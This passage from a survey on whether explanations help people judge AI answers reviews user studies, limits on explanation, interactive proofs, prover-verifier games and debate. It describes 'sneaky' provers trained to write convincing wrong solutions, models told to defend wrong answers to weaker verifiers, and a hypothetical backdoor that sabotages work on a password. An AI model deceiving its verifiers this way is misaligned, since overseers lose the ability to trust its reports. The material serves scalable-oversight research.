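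Researchers can use this framework to estimate how much an explanation could help before they recruit anyone. In a house-price example, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce an ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already had a person's estimate of the price, those facts would reduce the error by only 9 points, because the estimate already reflected much of the same information. These upper limits depend on the facts about the house and not on the explanation, so researchers can use them to decide that a study is not worth running, but not to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

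### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Experiments often find that explanations make people agree with an AI system more, including when it is wrong. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting the system's wrong answers.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong predictions and had no significant effect on accuracy. The main analysis did not show the drop in accuracy that the researchers had expected from the more persuasive explanations. An exploratory analysis suggested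 that persuasive text may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

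Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a task that put people closer to the position of a bounded judge. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but could rarely solve problems from India's advanced engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

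| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half the answers were right.)

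In the study by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer helped people a little, raising acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by about 5. Their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them is therefore stronger than their figures support. People who read the full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who read both sides, but they missed fewer right answers and accepted more wrong ones. Which condition is better depends on how much harm each mistake does, and in the biopsy example a false alarm does far more harm than a missed case.

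The experiment was also small, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition. At that size, chance alone would typically move the difference between two conditions by about 7 points, so the 6-point gap between 53% with no explanation and 47% with both sides could easily be luck.

### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people check the answer. Most explanations in these experiments instead describe how the system reached its answer, for example by marking the words or facts that influenced it most.

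Suppose a system has to say whether a film review is positive. The review opens by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The system answers "positive" and highlights the praise. The highlights accurately show what influenced the system, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with the wrong answer. By contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough for the reader to check the answer.

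Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results on whether people with AI help did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They did better in all five cases where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but in those experiments people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

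The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld applied the labels themselves to results already published, and it can be hard to decide whether an explanation allows checking. They classified an earlier experiment on logical reasoning as one where it did not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 48.5% when they saw only the model's answers, 55.5% with explanations by experts, and 72.5% with explanations by a language model, well above the model's own score.

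People who read the model's explanations answered correctly on 89.2% of the questions it got right and 47.5% of those it got wrong. The model was right 60% of the time, so their overall accuracy was 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5). An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an argument against the text. The result fits Fok and Weld's theory if these explanations allowed such checking. But the theory explains nothing if researchers wait to see that people did better before deciding that the explanations allowed checking. For a fair test, they would have to classify the explanations beforehand.

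Hullman and colleagues also think the theory is too strict, because an explanation that proves nothing can still help someone who has relevant knowledge. Fok and Weld themselves mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, which should make a physician suspicious. They expect such obvious signs of error to be rare, because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A system may also be right for a bad reason, in which case a suspicious physician rejects a correct answer.

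Even perfect checking has limited value if the AI is seldom right. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI names the correct category for 10% of images, and its explanations let people recognize with certainty when it is right. Avery, who gets 80% right alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who gets 50% right alone, reaches only 55% by doing the same.

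### The cost of checking

An explanation also helps only if people think checking it is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem alone or check the explanation, and these options differ in effort and chance of error. If a right answer is worth $1 and the AI is wrong one time in five, checking gains at most 20 cents per problem on average. The actual gain is smaller because a person who finds an error still has to solve the problem.

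The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people in total, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the exit was wrong.

The first study compared people who saw only the answer with people who also saw the route. The route made no notable difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares or on mazes of 25 by 25, where the researchers had expected it to help. It reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze alone was hard but following a coloured line was still fairly easy.

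Later studies varied how easy the explanation was to use and how much money a correct answer earned. Some people got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which took more effort to follow than a coloured line. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to use, and people relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more. Over-reliance therefore depends at least partly on effort and reward, rather than being simply a fixed weakness of human thinking.

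These mazes made the judge's task unusually easy, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible error that the AI never tried to hide. Fok and Weld also point out that finding a wall across one route does not rule out other routes. For a maze drawn on paper, a different explanation could prove that no route exists by highlighting an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit. A judge's ability to check an answer therefore depends on the kind of evidence the explanation offers as well as on the question.

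Outside the laboratory, a source is often the easiest thing to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations by language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced over-reliance. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links. A source can protect only readers who open it, unless readers can learn something from whether a source is given at all.

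### How much a simple explanation must leave out

A judge might instead want an explanation of the whole system, so as to know in advance when to trust it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a limit on such explanations. He treats the AI system as a function f that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. Complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Among all explanations of complexity k or less, let ε_f(k) be the smallest error that any of them achieves. Then

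if k < K(f), then ε_f(k) > 0

Any explanation simpler than the system it explains must be wrong about it somewhere. If the explanation had no error, it would compute the same function f as the system, so its program would also be a program for f. But because the explanation is simpler, that program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

Almost no system that answers yes or no based on ten yes-or-no facts can be described exactly by a program of 100 bits or less. Such a system has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,024 such systems, but fewer than 2^101 programs that short. Real systems are not random picks from this set, however, and many have patterns that a short description can use. Rao also shows that for smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.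 For example, dividing each input into ten ranges gives 1,000 combinations for three inputs and 10^20 for twenty.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the system's performance to the trade-off. They prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation short enough for people to understand, and complete faithfulness. A completely faithful explanation is one from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes. For a question x with answer y,

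−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives to y, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits needed per character. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant.

As with epiplexity, the sum is the length of a two-part description of the data. The first part is the explanation, and the second is the additional information needed to pick out y, which takes about −log Q(y | x) bits. Together they make a program for y, so their total length is at least that of the shortest such program. Suppose an answer takes a million bits to specify and a good system leaves 100,000 bits of surprise. Ignoring the small terms, the explanation needs at least 900,000 bits, or about 129,000 characters at 7 bits each.

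### Justifying one answer

Both theorems are consistent with a judge having a short, sound reason to accept a particular answer. A reader can check the factors of 8,051 without knowing anything about the program that found them. Fok and Weld make the same point about faithfulness, noting that people often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't accurately describe how they found the answer, but someone else can still use it to check the answer.

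Suzuki and Wang's inequality also sets no useful minimum on the length of an explanation for a yes-or-no question, because a tiny program can print either answer and C(y | x) is therefore never more than a small constant. An explanation such as "the system answers yes with a probability of exactly 97%" could be completely faithful to the system's behaviour on one such question, yet give the judge no reason to believe the answer.

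Rao's theorem guarantees an error somewhere, but the error may be tiny. Suppose a system follows a simple rule except on one randomly chosen input 1,000 bits long. An exact description must specify that input, which takes about 1,000 more bits. The rule alone is much simpler and is wrong on only one input in 2^1,000, so for most purposes it is an excellent explanation. But if that input were a password that made the system sabotage its user's work, the rule would be a terrible explanation, because average accuracy does not measure how much harm the exceptions do.

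Useful statements about a system can also be much simpler than the system. For example, "It never recommends a dose above 50 milligrams" may be true of a very complicated medical model. The theorem does not apply to this statement, because it does not predict the output for each patient and so is not an explanation in Rao's sense, but somebody still has to establish that it is true. Rao also shows that local explanations, which need to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs, can be much simpler than explanations of the whole system. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and leave limits on partial explanations to future work.

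The theorems understate the judge's difficulty in another respect, because they measure a program's length but not its running time. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this gap. A short, faithful explanation may therefore still take a judge too long to work through.

Some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, have no answer with a short justification because the evidence does not settle them. A judge who uses a system's forecast has to rely on the system's record in similar cases. A simple explanation of the system may be wrong about the very case the judge is deciding.

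## Can a weaker reader check an untrusted model's explanation?

A judge who can only read an explanation depends on what the speaker chose to put in it. If she can also ask questions that she picks at random after the speaker has committed to a claim, she can catch a lie without repeating the speaker's work. Complexity theorists introduced this kind of exchange in 1985 and call it an interactive proof.

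*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition, which requires completeness and soundness even when the prover has unlimited computation. The probability of catching a false claim comes from the verifier's random choices, so the guarantee holds for each individual claim, however often provers lie.

### Catching a lie with random questions

Suppose a fund approves an application if it has a sponsor or a published result. There are four kinds of application, and the rule approves three. A dishonest prover claims that the rule approves all four.

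The verifier first turns the rule into arithmetic. Let x be 1 if there is a sponsor and 0 if not, and let y do the same for a published result. Then

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

is 1 when the fund approves and 0 when it does not. The prover is claiming that the four values of g add up to 4.

1. The verifier asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), with x left open. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. Those add up to 3, so the prover cannot send it without exposing the lie. It sends 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
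2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it in for x. The prover's formula gives 11, so the prover must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11. The true total is 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 numbers could have rescued the prover.
3. The verifier asks for a formula for g(5, y). The true one, 5 − 4y, gives values at 0 and 1 that add up to 6. The prover needs 11, so it sends 5 + y.
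4. The verifier picks another number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 12. The verifier works out g(5, 7) herself, gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, and rejects the claim.

An honest prover always passes, while a dishonest one passes only if one of the two draws happens to favor it, which occurs at most 2 times in 101.

Listing the four cases would have been quicker here, but a rule with 100 yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 cases. If the rule has a short formula, the verifier can still check the total in about 100 rounds of this kind, drawing from a larger range of numbers to keep the risk low. A person could do the sums by hand for a small rule and use a computer for a large one.

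### IP = PSPACE

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a yes-or-no problem has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier exactly when a computer can solve it using an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, even if it needs exponential time. The class of problems with such proofs is called IP, and the class solvable within that memory limit is called PSPACE, so the theorem is written IP = PSPACE.

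PSPACE includes the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to cover every reply the opponent could make, which would make it far too long to read. A verifier who can question a powerful prover can check the answer in polynomial time, even if she doesn't trust the prover.

The method depends on the last step of the example, where the verifier worked out g(5, 7). No application has x = 5, so g(5, 7) has meaning only as arithmetic, and she needed the formula to compute it. If the fund dropped its rule and let a committee decide, she could ask the committee about any real application, but not about one with x = 5 and y = 7.

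Theorists model the committee as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. In work on AI oversight, a human-judgment oracle represents asking a person one small question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations may consult an oracle.

No cleverer method could work for every computation. One example is parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of "yes" verdicts among, say, 1,000 human judgments is odd. A single false verdict reverses the answer, and a verifier who repeats ten of the judgments has a 1% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues attribute the general result to a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan. This limit is one reason researchers turned to debate, where a second prover can point to the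 false verdict.

### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues keep the single prover but restrict the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result.

Suppose an AI system reaches a verdict by predicting how a person would answer each of 10,000 small questions. In the simplest of the paper's protocols, the system first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of its list of questions and answers, so it cannot change an entry later without the verifier noticing. It then uses an established cryptographic method to prove that it has a list with that fingerprint, and that the computation reaches the stated verdict if the answers are right. This step needs no human judgment because it takes the answers as given. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a person those questions.

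If more than a share ε of the answers are false, the chance that every check misses them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e⁻² ≈ 13.5%

If ε is 5%, the person answers 40 questions, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. Running the procedure three times lowers the chance of a miss to about 0.25%.

A person could take part in this because she only answers ordinary questions, while software does the cryptography. The guarantee holds against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Other versions hold against provers with unlimited computation, but they require more communication. They also require asking the person more questions when some questions depend on earlier answers.

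Robustness is harder to achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that a verdict that depends on a few answers means little because people make mistakes anyway, and that asking several people and taking the majority can add safety. But their motivating example is a long contract in which every passage has to be correct. If it has 1,000 clauses, one wrong answer can hide a bad clause. If five people judge each clause, three wrong answers out of 5,000 can still hide one. The verdict is then robust to only two wrong answers, so ε is 0.04% and the formula calls for 5,000 checks, as many as the whole review.

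A verdict on whether most clauses favour the buyer is robust to a few errors when the split is 700 to 300, but not when it is 501 to 499. It therefore fails the definition, which requires robustness for every possible input. Li and colleagues show that this requirement is a special case of a limit on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few hidden errors can reverse a claim.

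Errors in early answers cause a further problem when those answers determine which questions are asked later. Someone who misidentifies the law governing a contract may answer every later question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. A robust computation must also reach the right verdict despite errors of this kind.

The paper also gives a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. This can work for a database, which can be converted into such a polynomial, but not for a person, because the question would be about a random point like x = 5, where a person has no answer to give.

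Both protocols also require a written description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave to future work any experimental test and any task that nobody knows how to describe.

### Prover-verifier games

Researchers can train a verifier to find a checking rule instead of writing one themselves. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name prover-verifier games. A verifier network earns reward for answering yes-or-no questions correctly. A more powerful prover network sends it a message and earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept only messages that a prover cannot produce for a false claim.

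Whether the prover sends useful evidence can depend on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose the question is whether a number has smaller factors. If the verifier commits first, it can accept only two smaller numbers with the right product, and the prover then does best by sending real factors whenever they exist. If the prover commits first, it can send the same empty message for every number. Since most numbers have smaller factors, the verifier then does best by always saying "yes", which is the answer the prover is rewarded for.

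Anil's group tested the idea on small artificial problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to large language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. The prover and verifier were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, and the prover had to write a full solution with a final answer.

One prover was instructed to play either a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect and convincing ones. Any solution that fitted the role received a higher reward than any that did not, and among those that fitted, the reward increased with the verifier's score.

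In each training round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning against that verifier, on a separate set of problems. The sneaky role gave the verifier practice at catching deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. Software compared each final answer with the known one, so the method needs problems with known answers.

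The paper proves that if the verifier moves first, an equilibrium of the game corresponds to a complete and sound system. In such a system, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. The proof assumes provers can follow any strategy, but real networks can learn only some strategies, and training may not find the equilibrium.

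### What happened to people, and to accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues compared this with training for correct answers alone, which produced high accuracy, but people with limited time found the solutions hard to judge. In the game, the verifier became harder to fool from round to round, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the prover's writing had been trained only on feedback from the small verifier.

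However, the human judges were less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions. Its errors became subtler, and GPT-4 rated its individual steps as correct more often. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) presents the training as making text easier for humans to evaluate, but this is true only of the helpful prover's text. Unlike the verifier, the judges did not train against each new sneaky prover. A reader of an untrusted model's solution does not know whether a helpful or sneaky prover wrote it, so she benefits only if the developer has deployed a helpful one.

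The game also reduced accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the loss in the 2024 experiment at 20 percentage points, from 80% of problems solved by a model trained only to be correct to 60% with the game. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

In 2025, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day studied when the equilibria of such games amount to valid proof systems. The same year, Noga Amit and colleagues trained "self-proving" models, which must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier catches false claims by any prover, while the model's success in proving true ones is measured as an average over typical questions. This approach restores the guarantee of an interactive proof, but only for problems where someone can write the verifier.

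Training a prover to write solutions that a verifier can check can make its answers less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver is trained only to get answers right. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. A "sneaky" translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing arguments for a different one.

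Kim and Lee used small models, with a solver and translators built on Llama 2 and a verifier built on Qwen2. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% for the translated solutions and 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. They note that their ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether human readers benefit, because the translations weren't tested on people.

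### When a person does the checking

Unlike the verifier in a classical interactive proof, a person can make mistakes when checking a claim. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what a person can conclude from questioning a language model without seeing inside it. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. The person asks for details and checks them, and only passed checks count as evidence, however persuasive the model's other remarks are.

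To guard against false claims, the person needs two numbers for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when she carries out the check correctly, whatever the model replies. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes the check as she actually performs it:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes the check. A failed check sets the evidence to zero and ends the review with a rejection. If the person is willing to accept 5% of false claims, she accepts once the evidence reaches 20. The evidence for a false claim cannot grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to her questions.

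Each extra check increases the risk of rejecting a true claim, because the model may give an inadequate answer or the person may make a mistake. If an honest model answers adequately with probability at least a, the chance of accepting a true claim after K checks is at least the product of a × c over those checks. The person must also have enough time and attention to complete the required number of checks.

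Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) A and B is C. The verifier picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If C has even one wrong entry, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. For 20-by-20 matrices, assuming the person performs each check correctly about 99% of the time, five checks lead them to accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time.

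Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact check, but the paper assumes that a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so someone using it could accept up to 6.2% of false claims. The comparison depends on that assumption. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, that limit fell to 3.4%.

Random checks do much worse on a conference schedule. A wrong entry in C makes half of all random checks fail, but a clash between two sessions shows up only in the requirement it breaks. The paper considers ten sessions with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random draw picks that requirement only 1% of the time. An organizer who performs each check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% level. If each of her mistakes led to a rejection, a schedule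 that met every requirement would almost never pass that many. She would do better to go through the list of 100 once. Most arguments in ordinary language resemble the schedule, and many have no complete list of requirements to draw from.

The paper also reports simulations in which one language model questioned another. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 101 of the 151 right initial answers and 7 of the 47 wrong ones without a revision. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases. The rate was 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance.

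On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. Another pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. None of these simulations had the verifier use checks with a known chance of exposing an error, so they do not test the theorems. But they suggest that free questioning can fail when the verifier knows too little about the subject.

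No people took part. The nearest human evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite is a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if judges did well on average, that would not be enough to set c, because the limit must also hold when a model words its answers to make the check harder.

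## What does an opponent add when speakers choose which truths to tell?

Random checks can expose a false statement, but a speaker can also mislead a judge with true ones by choosing what to investigate and what to mention. Economists study this choice in models of persuasion, where a speaker who cares about the judge's decision controls part of what the judge learns. Many of these models rule out lying, which makes it easier to see how much damage selection alone does and how much of it an opponent can undo.

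### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and what he wants.

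Without an investigation she acquits everybody. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between, an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three out of seven innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

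which is just enough to convict. Of 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, a conviction rate of 60%. She knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but acquitting all 60 would also be wrong half the time.

No other investigation lets the prosecutor convict more than 60% of defendants. A rational judge's estimates of guilt must average 30% over all defendants, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. If she convicts a share c of defendants, each with a probability of guilt of at least 50%, they contribute at least 0.5c to that average. So 0.5c cannot exceed 0.3, and c cannot exceed 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, she could convict at most one third of defendants.

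The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody. The report gives her about 0.28 bits of information per case, which improves her forecasts. It doesn't make her decisions more accurate, because the prosecutor reveals just enough to change them.

Robertson studies a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. Such a judge is harder to persuade, but Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion even when she is extremely averse to that loss. If he underestimates her aversion, however, and aims for a 50% probability of guilt when she requires 60%, she acquits everybody.

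His advantage also depends on committing to the investigation before he knows how it will turn out. If he already knew who was guilty, could prove it and was free to stay silent, the judge could treat silence as a sign of innocence, and she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. If he knew but had no proof, he would call everyone guilty and she would ignore him. Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, treat all these situations in one framework. They predict that commitment reduces what the listener learns if the speaker can prove what he says and increases it if he can't, as in the trial.

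### A defence lawyer with a laboratory

Suppose a defence lawyer can order tests too. The prosecutor's investigation has singled out 60 people, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The defence tests them for a trace that is left by one in thirty guilty people and by no innocent people. The one person with the trace is certainly guilty. Of the other 59, only 29 (49.2%) are guilty, so the judge acquits them all and convictions fall from 60 to 1.

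The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one of the 30 innocent people. This leaves 29 guilty and 29 innocent people, and the judge convicts them again. Whenever a group mixes guilty and innocent people, one side can gain by splitting it. The contest therefore ends only when each group is entirely guilty or entirely innocent, and by then the judge knows who is guilty.

| What the judge has to go on | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
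|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor's word alone | 0 | 70 |
| An investigation that he designed in advance | 60 | 70 |
| Proof that he may show or withhold, with silence counted against him | 30 | 100 |
| Investigations by both sides, each free to order any test | 30 | 100 |

Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a general result for speakers with directly opposed preferences who can run independent investigations. With only two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, every equilibrium (a set of strategies where no speaker can gain by changing only their own) reveals the truth if at least one speaker has a real stake in what the judge learns.

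This result is strong, but it assumes that both sides can run a very wide range of tests. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that in general competition can increase or reduce what speakers reveal, depending on which signals each of them can produce. If a defence lawyer can't afford any tests, for example, the judge still believes what the prosecutor's evidence led her to believe.

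### When even a naive judge learns the truth

The judge in these examples reasons carefully and knows what everyone wants. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition can protect a less careful judge.

They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if she thinks strategically and knows both the relevant variables and the speakers' interests. For example, a used car might have an inspection report that grades it from 1 to 5, which the seller can show or withhold but not alter. A seller with a 5 shows the report. A buyer who sees no report can then conclude that the grade is at most 4, so a seller with a 4 also does better to show it, and so on down the scale. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the report, so the buyer can infer that a withheld report shows a 1.

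A naive buyer doesn't reason this way. If she assumes a car without a report is average, a 3, sellers whose cars are a 1 or a 2 withhold their reports, and she pays too much.

A rival dealer who has the same report and wants her to think badly of the car would solve her problem. The seller shows the report when the grade is 4 or 5, and the rival shows it when the grade is 1 or 2. If it is 3, neither has a reason to speak, and her guess is already right. She always gets the grade right just by believing what they show her. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but that it can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

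Vaccari (2023) restates the conditions as two equally informed speakers with conflicting interests, who would lose too much by misreporting to do it. The car example shows why equal information and conflicting interests matter. If the rival has never seen the report, grades 1 and 2 stay hidden. If both dealers want to sell a car, neither will mention that the buyer would be better off taking the bus, even if they argue over which car is best.

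If dealers could alter the report, the buyer could no longer trust everything they showed her. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two opposed speakers who can lie, where lying lowers a speaker's payoff by an amount that depends on the size of the lie. The model still has equilibria in which the decision-maker learns everything, but Vaccari argues that they are not plausible.

Showing evidence can also take time or money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when it does, there are conditions under which each speaker reveals less if the others reveal more. An extra speaker can therefore leave the listener worse off, because the existing speakers may stop producing evidence.

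### Five aspects and time for two arguments

A judge may also lack the time to hear everything the speakers are willing to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, consider a listener who can hear only two arguments about a case with five aspects. Each aspect favours debater 1 or debater 2, and whoever has at least three is in the right. Both debaters know all five aspects and the listener knows none. A debater can prove that an aspect favours him, but he cannot lie or raise an aspect that favours his opponent. The aspects can fall in 2^5 = 32 ways, and for each procedure Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts across them.

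In the first procedure, only debater 1 speaks, and he may present two arguments. If any two are enough to win, the listener is wrong in the ten cases where exactly two of the five aspects favor him. The listener makes fewer mistakes if she numbers the aspects and accepts only two from the group 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. If three or more aspects favor debater 1, he can always present an acceptable pair, because at least two of them must fall in the same group. The listener is now wrong in only four cases, where the only two aspects that favor him form an acceptable pair.

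If the two debaters speak at the same time and make one argument each, even the best rule does worse, with five wrong verdicts. One such rule places the aspects in a circle and lets debater 2 win if his aspect is next to debater 1's. In ten of the 32 cases, the outcome then depends on each debater guessing what the other will say, and the listener is wrong half the time in those cases.

The best results come from letting debater 2 hear the argument before he answers. This rule is wrong in only three cases:

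| Debater 1 raises aspect | Debater 2 wins if he answers with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 wins if he can raise an aspect in his favour that debater 2 cannot answer, because every aspect that would answer it also favours debater 1. For example, raising aspect 1 works if aspect 2 also favours him, and raising aspect 2 works if aspects 3 and 5 also favour him. The listener wrongly rules for him when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, favour him, and wrongly rules against him when exactly aspects 1, 3 and 5 do.

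A counting argument shows that no rule of this kind makes fewer than three mistakes. Debater 1 has five possible openings, so a rule gives him at most five winning combinations. If a single aspect were enough to win, he would win five cases that he should lose. A winning pair gives him one undeserved win, but it also lets him win three of the ten cases in which he has exactly three aspects, while a winning triple lets him win only one of the ten. With two pairs and three triples he wins at most nine of these cases, so the rule makes at least two undeserved wins and one undeserved loss. One pair leads to at least four mistakes, no pairs to at least five, and three or more pairs to at least three undeserved wins.

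### Why the same reply can mean different things

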